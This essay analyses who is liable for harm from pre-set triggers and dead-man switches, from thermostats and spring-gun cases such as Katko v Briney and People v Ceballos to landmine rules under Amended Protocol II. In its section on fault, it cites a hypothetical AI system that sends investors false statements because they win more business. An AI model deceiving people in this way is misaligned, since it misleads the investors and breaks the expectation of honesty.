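# Who is responsible for harm done by pre-set automatic triggers and dead-man switches

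## What a pre-set trigger is, and the questions it raises about responsibility

A pre-set trigger is an arrangement made in advance to carry out an action when a stated condition is met, with no further human decision. Thermostats, burglar alarms, landmines, stock-market trading halts and software that locks an account after five wrong passwords are all pre-set triggers. When one of them hurts somebody, nobody chose the harm at the moment it happened. Deciding who is responsible therefore means looking at who earlier chose the condition, armed the device or left it running.

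A heater with a thermostat shows the parts of a pre-set trigger. A workshop owner sets the dial to 25 degrees Celsius and goes home, and the heater switches off when the air reaches that temperature. The owner is the setter, the person or body that chooses the condition and the action and arms the trigger. The condition is air at 25 degrees, and the action is cutting the current. A sensor links the two, perhaps a metal strip that bends as it warms, and it responds only to the temperature at one spot on one wall. The waiting period is the time between setting the dial and the heater switching off, during which circumstances can change and someone can check, alter or remove the trigger. The dial is also an override, a way for a person to stop or reverse the action before or just after the trigger fires, because turning it up restarts the heater.

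Even here, two parties can share the role of setter. Most heaters also contain a safety cut-off. The manufacturer chose the temperature that triggers it, and the buyer arms it by plugging the heater in, usually without knowing what that temperature is.

### False firing, missed firing and dead-man switches

The owner wants a warm workshop that does not burn down, but the thermostat responds only to the temperature at its sensor. It can therefore fail the owner in two ways even when no part has broken. If afternoon sun falls on the sensor, the heater goes off in a cold room and the pipes freeze. This is a false firing, in which the trigger acts when the setter's purpose did not call for it. If a draught cools the sensor while rags piled against the heater begin to scorch, the heater stays on. This is a missed firing, in which the trigger does not act although the setter's purpose called for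 it.

Parts also break. In June 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) published a recall of about 255,000 small tower heaters, *Vornado Air Recalls SRTH Small Room Tower Heaters Due to Fire Hazard* (2026). The fan blade can come off its shaft, which makes the heater overheat, and melted parts can catch fire if the thermal cut-off or fuse does not act in time. Vornado had received 32 reports of overheating, eight of them involving fire. An earlier recall, CPSC's *Atomi Recalls Smart Heaters Due to Fire and Burn Hazards* (2024), covered about 99,400 heaters that could turn on without any input from the user, which is close to a false firing. That recall followed a single report and no injuries. Both companies offered refunds, and neither notice contains a finding that anyone was careless.

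A thermostat responds to an event, while a dead-man switch acts when an expected human signal stops. For example, CPSC rules require a walk-behind power mower to have a brake that stops the blade within three seconds when the operator lets go of the control bar. Google's Inactive Account Manager works similarly over months, giving a nominated person access to an account its holder has stopped using. The mower's switch is fail-safe because letting go stops the blade, whereas a bomb that explodes when its carrier releases a grip is fail-deadly.

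A dead-man switch fires when its operator goes silent, whatever the reason. An account holder may have died, be in hospital or simply have moved to another email provider. The switch can also fail to fire when it should. For example, tape wound round a mower's bar keeps the blade turning after the operator falls. The operator can prevent the switch from firing just by holding on, but after collapsing can no longer intervene, despite being the person best placed to do so.

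### Why it is hard to say who answers for the harm

*Director of Public Prosecutions v K (a Minor)*, a 1990 English case, concerned a 15-year-old schoolboy who had made a trigger more or less by accident. He took a test tube of acid from a chemistry lesson to the washroom, heard others coming, panicked, and poured the acid into an upturned hot-air drier. He went back to class, intending to return later. The next person to use the drier got acid in the face.

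The drier worked as a trap, though K had not designed it as one, and his case has most of the features that make responsibility hard to assign. The injury came after his decision, when he was in another room and could not prevent it. The drier was a victim-activated device, one set off by the person it harms, and that person had done nothing wrong. In other cases an innocent third party sets off the trigger and someone else is harmed. Some dead-man switches go off when the setter dies, so the setter cannot be punished for the harm, though a claimant may still be able to sue the estate.

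K also acted alone, which is unusual. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes the many organisations behind an AI system that helps doctors diagnose patients. One firm trains the underlying model, another prepares medical data, others adapt the model and write the software around it, and a healthcare provider uses the resulting system. The power to design the system and the power to stop it therefore lie with different people. The firm that prepared the data may have shaped the system a great deal without ever meeting a patient, and the provider, which can stop using the system, may have had little say in its design.

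That problem is older than software. The Law Commission notes that English negligence law took its modern form from *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, in which the drinker's claim was against the distant producer, not the retailer. The Commission considers it still unclear which duties each firm in an AI supply chain owes to the person at the end of it.

### Fault, strict liability and causation

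If the workshop heater starts a fire and a lodger upstairs is hurt, the owner's legal position depends heavily on the owner's state of mind.

Intent covers harm that the setter wants. LexisNexis' *State of mind* explains that in English criminal law it also covers consequences that a defendant knows are virtually certain, even if the defendant doesn't want them. An owner who rigs the heater to burn the building for the insurance money, knowing that the lodger is virtually certain to die, intends the death in this second sense, even if the owner regrets it.

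Recklessness means consciously disregarding the risk of the harmful result, according to Open Casebook's *Mens Rea*, which sets out the definitions in the Model Penal Code, a template many US states have drawn on. The owner who has seen scorch marks on the wall and leaves the heater running anyway is reckless.

A person can be negligent without being aware of a risk if they should have been aware of it. The owner who never looked at the wall, for example, may be negligent. In civil law, negligence is also a claim for compensation, in which the injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the harm.

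All of these are forms of fault liability, which requires proof of intent, recklessness or negligence. Strict liability, of which product liability is the usual example, is legal responsibility for harm without proof of fault. Under the regime that the UK and other European countries adopted from the 1980s, a person injured by a defective product can claim against its producer, or in some circumstances the importer or supplier. According to the Law Commission, one purpose of this regime is to place responsibility on those best able to reduce the harm and insure against it.

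Recklessness is particularly hard to apply to pre-set triggers because the setter often knows what kind of thing may happen without knowing of any particular instance. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system write to investors with no human check. The system starts sending false statements because they win more business. Knowingly or recklessly making such statements can be a crime. The company didn't know of any particular statement, so a prosecutor would have to show that it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. K's case was easier because the court found that he knew "full well" that he had created a dangerous situation, and he was gambling only that nobody would use one particular drier before he got back to it.

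To prove causation, the claimant or prosecutor must first show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and then that it was a reasonably foreseeable result. A defendant can reply that an intervening cause, something unconnected with the original conduct, broke the chain of causation. This reply is often weak for setters. When a person opens a door and sets off a device wired to it, it is difficult to call that act unconnected with the setter's conduct, because it is exactly what the setter provided for.

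Negligence requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the precise way it happens, so people who set automatic triggers may be liable for accidents they could not have predicted in detail. The Law Commission's test case is a household robot that has passed an enormous number of safety tests and then, for reasons nobody can discover, injures an infant while cleaning. The makers could argue that nobody could have foreseen this, but a machine that shares a floor with an infant might obviously hurt the infant somehow. Their better defence is that they took every reasonable precaution and so broke no duty. If that defence succeeds, the infant has no claim in negligence against them, even though the injury was foreseeable.

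Lawyers call such an outcome a liability gap. Philosophers use the term responsibility gap for cases where a machine causes harm and, arguably, no person can fairly be held responsible. The Law Commission expects gaps mainly with systems that adapt and act on their own, since a device that follows fixed rules is easier to predict and control. It also points out that plenty of harm done by humans leads to no liability either, so a gap is not necessarily a defect in the law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, was more confident in a July 2026 statement. The law firm Stevens & Bolton summarises the statement as saying that English law is generally flexible enough to deal with non-deliberate AI harms through familiar doctrines such as negligence and causation.

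### The guilty mind and the moment of setting

For most offences, criminal law requires the guilty mind (*mens rea*) to be present at the same time as the guilty act (*actus reus*). *Beyond the Present Fault Paradigm*, an article on English criminal law, labels the moment when the two must coincide T1. A pre-set trigger seems at first to avoid this rule, because the setter may be asleep when the gun goes off or the acid sprays.

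Treating the setting of a trigger as the act satisfies the rule that act and intent must coincide. *§ 15.02 Temporal Concurrence*, part of an American criminal-law text, gives two contrasting examples. In the first, a woman plans to kill a man, drops the plan, befriends him, and later kills him in a blameless hunting accident. She is not guilty of criminal homicide, because she never acted while she intended to kill him. In the second, she shoots him meaning to kill, and he dies in hospital three months later, by which time she is sincerely sorry. She is guilty of murder, because she intended to kill him when she fired. Someone who arms a device meaning it to kill is in the same position as the shooter, with the waiting period in place of the three months. Legislators can also make the setting itself a crime, as section 31 of the *Offences Against The Person Act, 1861* did for spring guns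 set with intent to kill or seriously injure.

This solution does not cover a setter who arms a device innocently and only later learns that it is dangerous. The same text explains why with the example of a person who breaks into a house to escape the cold and decides to steal only once inside. That person has not committed burglary as traditionally defined, because the intent came after the entry. By the same logic, the innocent setter had no guilty mind at T1.

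The House of Lords addressed much of this problem in *Regina v Miller* (1982). Miller fell asleep in an empty house with a lighted cigarette, which set fire to his mattress. When he woke, he moved to another room rather than put the fire out. The Lords upheld his conviction for arson. Lord Diplock saw no reason to exclude from criminal liability a failure to take measures within one's power "to counteract a danger that one has oneself created", provided the person has the required state of mind at the time of the failure. The Lords later abandoned the broad test of recklessness they had used in *Miller*, but the principle about self-created dangers survived. The waiting period of a pre-set trigger therefore matters legally, because a setter who discovers the danger and could disarm the device may be guilty for leaving it armed.

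### Control, knowledge and tracing

Moral responsibility does not always match legal liability. A company can owe compensation under strict liability without deserving blame, while a person can deserve blame for something no court would punish. Philosophers usually say that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it, as *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains. On one standard view, described in the encyclopedia's entry *Moral Responsibility*, control means that the person could have done otherwise.

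The first of these entries applies the knowledge condition to a simple trigger. John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. The excuse weakens if he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button, because then his ignorance may be his own fault. Someone who sets a trigger without asking what else could activate its sensor is in much the same position.

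Philosophers disagree about how precisely John must have foreseen the result. Some hold that he must have believed that exactly this kind of event, a broken arm, could follow. Others think it enough that he believed someone might get hurt. A person who sets a trigger in advance can rarely picture the particular accident, so on the stricter view many setters would escape blame for what their devices did. The looser view is closer to how courts treat foreseeability in negligence.

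When the trigger fires, the setter may meet neither condition, being absent, unaware or dead. The usual response is tracing, which grounds responsibility for a later outcome in an earlier choice that the person controlled and understood, though philosophers dispute how widely it applies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls this responsibility derivative. According to the *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Michael Zimmerman holds that even foreseen consequences add nothing to the blame a person already deserves for deciding to do wrong. If he is right, two people who make the same wrongful decision to arm identical devices are equally blameworthy even if one device kills a passer-by and the other never fires, although criminal courts would convict only the person whose device killed someone of homicide.

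### Four questions to ask of any trigger

Arguments about harm from pre-set triggers turn largely on four matters of fact, whether the device is a spring gun or an AI agent.

1. What did the setter know? This covers who was likely to meet the condition and what would happen to them, as well as anything the setter avoided finding out. It decides between intent, recklessness, negligence and no fault at all.
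2. What could the condition tell apart? K's drier would have sprayed anyone who used it. A setter who knows that the sensor responds in the same way to a burglar and a firefighter has accepted the risk to both.
3. What did people do in the waiting period? They may have inspected the device, put up a warning, or learned of a danger and left it alone, as Miller did.
4. Who could have stopped it? An override protects people only if someone knows the trigger is about to fire, can reach the override, and has time to use it. That person need not be the setter, and may never have heard of the device.

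## Spring guns: liability for a trap set in advance

A spring gun is a loaded firearm, fixed in place and rigged to fire when someone trips a wire or opens a door. In the late eighteenth century, English landowners set more and more of them in their woods against poachers, along with mantraps, steel jaws that snap shut on a leg. Judges in England and America spent a century and a half working out what an absent owner owes someone his gun has shot. Separate rules cover booby-traps in war.

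Those people were a mixed group, since anyone could set off a trip wire. The victims included maidservants, clergymen, courting couples, boys looking for birds' nests, members of the owner's family and the owner's own gamekeepers, according to a London Review of Books review of Stuart Haddon-Riddoch's *Rural Reflections*, a history of trapmaking. In 1785 a Hampshire gentleman saw four poachers in mantraps, one dead and three with broken thighs.

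### Ilott v Wilkes and the warned trespasser

In *Ilott v Wilkes*, which the Court of King's Bench decided in 1820, a man gathering nuts in a private wood stepped on a wire and set off a spring gun, which wounded him. The owner had hidden nine or ten spring guns in the wood, and the man had notice of them. He sued the owner and lost. The judges agreed that the owner could not lawfully have wounded him in person, so they had to explain why the owner's absence made a difference.

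The judges gave two reasons for not holding the owner liable. Mr Justice Best argued that severe measures were justified by necessity, because an owner who is away cannot turn trespassers out by moderate force. He added that gentlemen who could not preserve their game would leave the countryside, depriving the poor of their kindness and the government of unpaid magistrates. Mr Justice Holroyd argued that because the nut-gatherer knew about the guns, firing the gun "was his act" and not the owner's.

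Judge Sherman of the Supreme Court of Connecticut examined both arguments in *Johnson v. Patterson* (1840). The defendant had given his neighbour notice and then scattered poisoned meal where the neighbour's fowls kept trespassing. Sherman thought the notice adequate but still held the defendant liable. He rejected Best's argument quickly, since Connecticut had no great landowners threatening to move away, and spent longer on Holroyd's.

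Sherman began with what each man intended. The nut-gatherer meant to trespass but hoped to avoid the guns, so with respect to his intentions, the shot was an accident. The owner meant the gun to shoot whoever stepped on the wire. Sherman then imagined an owner who announces that he will be in his hundred-acre field with a loaded gun and fires at the first person to enter. Everyone agreed that such a shooting was unlawful, even though the trespasser knew the danger as well as the nut-gatherer did.

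His next example most weakens the argument that treading on the wire makes the shot the victim's own act. A neighbour with a right of way across the field knows about the spring gun, crosses anyway and treads on the wire. English lawyers accepted that the setter was liable to him. But the neighbour sets off the gun exactly as a trespasser would, so the argument should apply to both of them. The real difference is that the trespasser had no right to be there, and the judges in *Ilott* had already conceded that trespassing does not justify being shot.

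Holroyd had also conceded that an owner who stood by and let a trespasser tread on the wire would be responsible for the injury. Sherman pointed out that, on this view, an owner becomes innocent by walking away from a gun he intends to go off. He also objected that if knowing the penalty made a person responsible for suffering it, a state could justly punish every offence with death as long as it announced this beforehand.

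In *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (1926), the American legal scholars Bohlen and Burns added that a person who knowingly faces a danger has not consented to the injury, and that a victim's carelessness is no defence for someone who meant to hurt him. They found no American court that had fully followed *Ilott*.

### Bird v Holbrook, the 1827 Act and traps left by others

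The defendant in *Bird v Holbrook* grew expensive tulips in a walled garden nearly a mile from his house. After thieves took flowers and roots worth more than £20, he set a spring gun with wires running across the paths about fifteen inches above the ground. Bird went in to fetch a stray peafowl, and the gun injured him. Nobody had told him about the gun, and he won his claim in May 1828.

In *Bird v Holbrook*, Mr Justice Burrough reasoned that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". That principle does not depend on a warning, and if the judges in *Ilott* had applied it, the nut-gatherer would have won. Best, who had sat in *Ilott* and was now chief justice of the Court of Common Pleas, relied on the missing notice instead. According to Bohlen and Burns, he took it as a sign that the owner had set the gun to injure people rather than deter them. That inference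 is sensible, because a gun that nobody knows about cannot keep anybody out. But making liability depend on notice meant that an owner who put up a warning sign could shoot harmless people without being liable.

Parliament had already legislated by then. *Ilott* had caused a public outcry, and the clergyman and wit Sydney Smith wrote of lords of the manor "panting to hear the click of the trap". Lord Suffield, a Norfolk landowner, introduced the bill that became the Act of 1827. The Act made it a misdemeanour to set a spring gun, mantrap or similar "engine" with intent to kill or seriously injure a trespasser or anyone else who came into contact with it. Setting the device was itself the crime, so prosecutors did not have to wait until someone was hurt, and a warning board was no defence.

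Parliament re-enacted the offence in section 31 of the Offences against the Person Act 1861, with a maximum of three years' penal servitude. The section exempted ordinary vermin traps, as well as devices set inside a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise to protect the house.

Section 31 also applies to people who did not set the device. The side-note in the Irish Statute Book describes the offence as setting spring guns "or allowing the same to remain". Anyone who "knowingly and wilfully" lets another person's device stay armed in a place he occupies, or later comes to occupy, is treated as having set it himself with the same intent. Suppose a woman buys a cottage, finds a shotgun wired to the shed door and leaves it there. She has committed the same offence as the man who set it, even though she did not choose what would set it off, where it was aimed or which cartridge it held.

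This goes further than *Miller*, the case of the smouldering mattress. Miller was guilty because he ignored a danger he had created, but the cottage buyer did not set the gun. She is responsible because she knows about it and controls the shed. The section does not cover a visitor who notices the wire and says nothing, because he does not occupy the place. At least on its wording, it also does not cover a buyer who never looks in the shed and so does not know about the gun.

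Prosecutors rarely use section 31, but they did in *R v Cockburn*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2008. Nigel Cockburn had welded about 20 four-inch nails to heavy steel plate. He hung the object from the roof frame of his shed and wired it to the door so that it would swing down at anyone who came in. In July 2006, an army officer who was lawfully searching the property pushed the door open. He was holding an arm across his face as a precaution, and a nail went into his forearm.

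The jury acquitted Cockburn of wounding with intent to do grievous bodily harm and convicted him of setting a mantrap with intent. He argued that the verdicts were illogical, but the Court of Appeal disagreed because the offences require different states of mind. For the wounding charge, the prosecution had to prove that he meant to cause really serious harm. Under section 31 it was enough that he "recognised the risk of death or grievous bodily harm", which in practice is closer to recklessness than to intent. A person can recognise that a spiked weight might blind a visitor without intending to blind anyone. The Act's wording fits this reading, since it covers a trap set so that it "may" cause such harm.

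Cockburn's main argument was that a weight falling under gravity is not an "engine". He relied on a 1964 case, *Munks*, in which a man had rigged electric wires at a French window to keep his wife out of the house. Munks's conviction was quashed because the device was electrical, not mechanical. The judges in Cockburn's case held that his swinging spikes were mechanical enough, and said that a deep pit with lethal spikes at the bottom would also count as a mantrap. They did not overrule *Munks*, but suggested that the Crown had conceded too much in it. Oddly, section 31 therefore makes it a crime to set a trap with nails but apparently not with mains electricity, even though the victim may be just as badly hurt.

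### Katko v Briney

Bertha Briney, a defendant in *Katko v. Briney* (Supreme Court of Iowa, 1971), had inherited a farmhouse that nobody had lived in since 1957. Intruders broke in repeatedly over ten years, most recently on 8 June 1967. She and her husband Edward had boarded up the windows and put up "no trespass" signs, and Edward said he had complained many times to the sheriffs of two counties.

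On 11 June they tied a 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from its trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, but at Bertha's suggestion he lowered it to hit the legs. They nailed tin over the bedroom window, so nobody outside could see the gun. They posted no warning, and Edward admitted at trial that he had wanted to keep the element of surprise.

The gun stayed armed for 35 days. On the evening of 16 July Marvin Katko, a petrol-station attendant, broke in with a friend to steal old bottles and fruit jars. When he pulled the bedroom door, the shot blew away much of his leg above the ankle, including part of the bone. He spent 40 days in hospital and was left with a shortened leg. He pleaded guilty to a minor theft, paid a $50 fine and sued the Brineys. A local jury awarded him $20,000 in actual damages and $10,000 in punitive damages, which are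 meant to punish the defendant and deter others.

The Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the verdict with one dissent. Chief Justice Moore held that owners may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force likely to kill or cause serious injury, unless the intruder is committing a violent felony or endangering life. He relied on the *Restatement of Torts*, an authoritative summary of American law on civil wrongs. The *Restatement* says that an owner who may not inflict such harm in person cannot gain the right to inflict it by machine merely by giving notice. The Brineys would therefore have been liable even if they had put up a sign warning of the spring gun. American law on the effect of notice had moved to the opposite position from *Ilott*.

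Lowering the aim made a death less likely, but it did not protect the couple from liability either, because a shotgun wound to the leg is still a serious injury. It also weakened Edward's claim that he "did not intend to injure anyone", because a couple who discuss whether to hit the stomach or the legs have pictured a person standing in the doorway. Edward also never explained why he had used a loaded shell.

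In dissent, Justice Larson thought the trial judge had not properly asked the jury to decide whether the Brineys intended to injure an intruder. Both Brineys had testified that they meant the gun to frighten intruders, and Edward said of the shot that he "didn't think it would go through quite that hard". But the judge's list of what Katko had to prove covered only the trap, the excessive force, the injury and the causal link between them. Another instruction told the jury that the law prohibited spring guns set "for the purpose of harming trespassers". Larson could not tell whether the jurors had held the Brineys liable for meaning to hurt someone or simply for setting the gun, and he would have ordered a new trial.

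Larson was right about the instructions. But the jurors also awarded punitive damages, which required them to find malice or a wanton and reckless disregard for others. Larson wrote that liability should rest on "intentional, reckless, or grossly negligent" conduct, so the jury had already found a state of mind that his test would accept. He could reply, however, that Katko's claim had alleged only a deliberate injury.

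Larson also objected that punitive damages gave a burglar a windfall from his own crime. The majority did not decide whether such damages were proper in a case like this, because the Brineys' lawyers had not raised the objection at trial. Many Iowans shared Larson's unease. Coverage Opinions quotes letters to the *Des Moines Register* from the weeks after the decision, in which one reader wanted the law rewritten and another called what the Brineys had done "a despicably cowardly act".

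### The "were he present" rule

The Iowa decision allowed for some spring guns. Under American tort law, an owner may do by device what he could lawfully do in person, so he is not liable for shooting an intruder with a spring gun if he would have been entitled to shoot that particular intruder himself.

The rule is strict because the owner's liability depends on who the intruder really was. An owner at home who shoots a lost drunk has a defence if he reasonably took the man for a murderous burglar, but an owner whose spring gun shoots the same man has no defence.

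Bohlen and Burns admitted that this looks unfair at first, because the owner would not be liable if he had hired a guard who made the same reasonable mistake. Their answer, drawn from *State v. Green*, a 1921 South Carolina case, is that a person who pleads mistake must show that he actually believed he was in danger. However suspicious the circumstances, someone on the spot might have seen that the visitor was harmless. An owner who leaves a gun in his place denies the visitor that chance, so he bears the risk that the person shot is harmless.

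They thought one exception was arguable. If a householder sets a gun only at night, in an occupied house, an innocent person is very unlikely to set it off. If one does, the householder might be compared to a man who fires carefully at a murderous attacker and hits a bystander who suddenly appears, and who is generally not liable. They conceded that no court had accepted this argument. The comparison is also incomplete, because the householder had time to find a safer method and the man under attack did not.

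### People v. Ceballos

American prosecutors brought spring-gun cases long before *Katko*. Bohlen and Burns report two of them. In Virginia, the owner of a shoe-repair shop was found guilty of second-degree murder after a spring gun killed a policeman checking the door. In Missouri, a stallholder was found guilty of manslaughter after a spring gun killed a 17-year-old burglar over stock worth less than six dollars. Common-law jurisdictions still differ over killings of this kind. Getzler's *Use of Force in Protecting Property* explains that some allow no defence to murder when a person uses excessive force, while others reduce the crime to manslaughter.

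The Supreme Court of California's *People v. Ceballos* (1974) decided whether a criminal defendant could use the "were he present" rule. Don Ceballos lived alone above his garage in San Anselmo. Thieves took tools in March 1970, and on 12 May he found pry marks on the garage doors. The next day he mounted a loaded .22 pistol inside, aimed at the centre of the doors and wired to fire if one opened several inches. Two days later, while he was out, two unarmed boys came back to the house. One of them, Stephen, 16, forced the lock with a crowbar and pulled the door, and the bullet hit him in the face.

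A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and the judge put him on probation. On appeal he argued that he could lawfully have shot a burglar if he had been at home, so he could lawfully set a pistol to do it while he was away. The court unanimously refused to apply that rule in criminal cases.

The first reason was that a person on the spot may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, whereas mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion". They endanger children, firefighters and police officers as well as burglars. This reason depends on what a wire can detect, and it would be weaker if a device could reliably tell a burglar from a child. But the device would also have to detect when a burglar had dropped his crowbar and was running away. Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, a column on old cases and new technology, raised *Katko* in connection with security robots.

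The second reason came from the Model Penal Code's drafters, who had objected that under the "were he present" rule "liability depends upon fortuitous results". Whether Ceballos committed a crime by wiring the pistol on 13 May would depend on whether a violent robber or a teenager happened to open the door. Luck often matters elsewhere in criminal law too. A man who shoots to kill and misses is guilty of a lesser crime than one who hits, but he is guilty of something either way, and he knows it when he pulls the trigger. Under the rule Ceballos wanted, he could not have known when he armed the pistol whether he was breaking the law.

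The court added that Ceballos would have lost even under the rule he relied on. Deadly force is justified against a burglary only if the burglary threatens death or serious injury, and this one could not, because nobody was on the premises except the two boys. Ceballos had cited an earlier case in which a café owner hid inside his café after dark and lawfully shot a burglar. The court distinguished that case partly because the café owner was there. The phrase "were he present" is difficult to apply because an owner's presence is often what makes a burglary dangerous enough to justify shooting. An owner who was away cannot rely on that danger to justify a trap in an empty garage.

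### The argument from cost, and the Model Penal Code

The Supreme Court of California cited a view contrary to the "were he present" rule, from Posner's *Killing or Wounding to Protect a Property Interest* (*Journal of Law and Economics*, 1971). *Bird v Holbrook* can illustrate an economic argument for a more permissive rule. The tulip grower had lost £20 worth of plants from a garden he could not see from his house. A night watchman might have cost more than the tulips were worth, while a spring gun costs little and works all night. If the owner puts up a notice, thieves can avoid injury at no cost by staying out. A flat ban therefore forces him to choose between being robbed and paying for guards. On this view, courts should ask in each case how valuable the property was, what other protection was available and whether the owner gave a warning.

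Courts already reason this way about milder devices. Bohlen and Burns found that owners were not liable to trespassers who cut themselves on barbed wire or spiked railings, even though an owner could not lawfully have inflicted such cuts on a harmless trespasser in person. The injuries are slight, there is often no other practical way to protect the land, and people either see the fence or know that such fences are common. For devices like these a warning does matter, because it deters people and serves as the "keep out" a guard would have shouted.

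They refused to extend this reasoning to guns, because they considered the value of a life and the value of property "grossly disproportionate". The argument from cost has weaknesses even for someone who weighs everything in money and may not accept that judgment. Much of the harm falls on people who are not thieves, such as Bird, and a notice does not protect people who cannot read it or whose job requires them to enter. The owner also has cheaper options than a watchman. After 1827, according to the London Review of Books, English estates loaded their spring guns with harmless shot or with none, and often left the old warning boards up as a bluff. A loaded gun should therefore be compared with one that only makes a loud bang, and all it adds is the injury.

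English law allowed devices that made a loud bang but were unlikely to kill or seriously injure anyone. In *Wootton v Dawkins* (1857), which Bohlen and Burns describe, a man trod on a wire and an explosion knocked him down and slightly injured his face. He could not recover under the 1827 Act because nothing showed that the device was likely to cause death or serious injury.

The Model Penal Code sets a similar limit. Under section 3.06(5), a person who uses a device to protect property has a defence only on three conditions. The device must not be designed to cause death or serious injury, or known to create a substantial risk of it. Using it must be reasonable in the circumstances as the person believes them to be. It must also be of a kind customarily used for the purpose, unless the owner has taken reasonable care to warn likely intruders. Barbed wire meets these conditions, and an alarm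 gun with a notice probably does too. A loaded shotgun fails the first condition, even if the owner gives a warning.

FindLaw notes that American laws specifically against booby-trapping a home are uncommon, so much still depends on case law. Some states have adopted the Code's test, including Hawaii (*HRS 0703 0306*) and Tennessee (*Use of device to protect property*). *Commentary on §703-306* explains that Hawaii's provision allows devices that may cause "bodily discomfort or injury", within strict limits. The provision also lets a person use deadly force against a burglar who has threatened deadly force, but not leave a deadly device to do so. Hawaii's legislators, like the Californian judges, therefore distinguish between what an owner may do in person and what he may do with a device.

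The word "known" in the first condition partly answers Larson's objection. An owner who did not realise that his device could maim someone would satisfy that condition. Edward Briney would not, because the Iowa court found that he was well aware of his shotgun's power.

### One door, three people

Suppose a man goes out, leaving a loaded shotgun wired to his front door and a lodger asleep upstairs. A notice on the door warns of the gun. The gun would wound any of three people who might open the door while he is away: a burglar who has read the notice and means to kill the lodger, a small child who cannot read, or a firefighter who has come because of smoke and does not stop to read the notice.

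| Rule | Violent burglar | Child | Firefighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| English common law, 1820–28 (compensation) | No claim, because he knew of the gun | Probably succeeds, because the notice told the child nothing | Probably succeeds, because a firefighter is entitled to enter |
| Section 31 of the 1861 Act (crime) | Owner guilty from the moment of setting | Same | Same |
| American "were he present" rule (compensation) | Owner not liable | Owner liable, despite the notice | Owner liable, despite the notice |
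| California after *Ceballos* (crime) | No "were he present" defence | Same | Same |
| Model Penal Code section 3.06(5) (crime) | No defence of protecting property | Same | Same |

Small changes to the facts alter some of these results. If the lodger has gone out, the burglar no longer threatens anybody's life, and the authorities disagree. The *Restatement* would still allow deadly force to stop certain break-ins at a dwelling, but the Californian judges expressly declined to go that far. If the man arms the gun only after sunset and disarms it by sunrise, he commits no offence under section 31, whoever it shoots, even the firefighter, because Parliament exempted guns set during those hours in a dwelling house to protect it. A prosecutor would have to find another charge.

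## Landmines and autonomous weapons: who answers for what the sensor selects

An anti-personnel landmine works like a spring gun, but armies use it on a much larger scale. A soldier buries and arms it, and it explodes when somebody steps on it. The spring-gun rulings do not settle whether this is lawful, because they depend largely on what the owner could lawfully have done in person, and a soldier in wartime may shoot an enemy soldier on sight. But a mine's fuse responds to weight, so a farmer can set it off as easily as a soldier can. The mine may also stay armed for decades after the fighting ends, when there are no enemy soldiers left to stop.

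The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), known as Amended Protocol II, is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The protocol lets armies lay mines but requires them to maintain them until they are removed or destroyed. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans victim-activated anti-personnel mines.

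### What Amended Protocol II asks of an army that lays mines

The Protocol makes each party to a conflict "responsible for all mines, booby-traps, and other devices employed by it". In context, this means the party must clear, remove, destroy or maintain the devices. The Protocol does not require it to compensate the people they hurt.

The Protocol's main test applies when a mine is laid. The Protocol prohibits indiscriminate use, which it defines as placing a mine, for example, where there is no military objective or where the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander therefore cannot defend himself by saying he was far away when the mine exploded. He must also take feasible precautions, and in deciding what is feasible he must consider the mine's long-term effect on local people for as long as the minefield exists.

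The Protocol also imposes duties once mines are laid. The army must record their location, using coordinates tied to at least two reference points, along with their number, type, fuse, lifetime and the date and time of laying. It must record each booby-trap individually. When active fighting ends, each side must use its records to protect civilians on the ground it holds, and give the other side and the UN Secretary-General its records for ground it has lost. It may withhold some records while the two armies are still on each other's territory.

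Under the Protocol, whoever controls the ground is responsible for clearing its mines. An army that captures a minefield must maintain the fences and guards as far as it can until the mines are gone, even if it laid none of them. The army that laid them owes technical and material help, if the new occupier will accept it. This division is practical because only the occupier can reach the mines, but it needs the other army to tell it where they are, so the arrangement depends on enemies sharing maps. English law is harsher on a cottage buyer who knowingly leaves a spring gun armed than the Protocol is on the occupier.

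### How a mine expires: a field of 10,000

Under the Protocol, an army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand must use mines that expire unless it marks and fences the area, has soldiers monitor it to keep civilians out, and clears the mines before leaving. Anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft must always expire.

Mines that expire use two mechanisms. The first is self-destruction, in which the mine blows itself up after a set time. The back-up is self-deactivation, in which an essential part, such as the battery, runs down permanently. The back-up is fail-safe because the mine stops working when it loses power.

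The Technical Annex sets the standards. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine 120 days after laying. Suppose an army lays 10,000:

- By day 30, at least 9,000 should have destroyed themselves, which leaves up to 1,000 in the ground.
- By day 120, at most 10 of the original 10,000 should still work.
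- If 1,000 did survive the first 30 days, the back-up must have disabled 990 of them, a success rate of 99%.

The Annex sets no target for the days in between, so up to 1,000 mines could stay live for most of three months. The 990 dead mines still contain explosive, and neither a villager nor a deminer can tell them from the ten live ones from the outside, so whoever clears the field has to treat all 1,000 as live. The figures are also standards for how manufacturers design and build the mines, so an army whose mines did well on the test range but badly in frozen mud has not obviously broken the rule.

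Expiry limits how long a mine stays active but doesn't change what sets it off. On day 10, an expiring mine will kill a farmer as readily as a mine from the 1940s would. Expiry also weakens the defence over time, since an attack on day 130 meets almost no working mines. An army that wants to hold a border for years must keep laying new minefields or go back to fences and guards.

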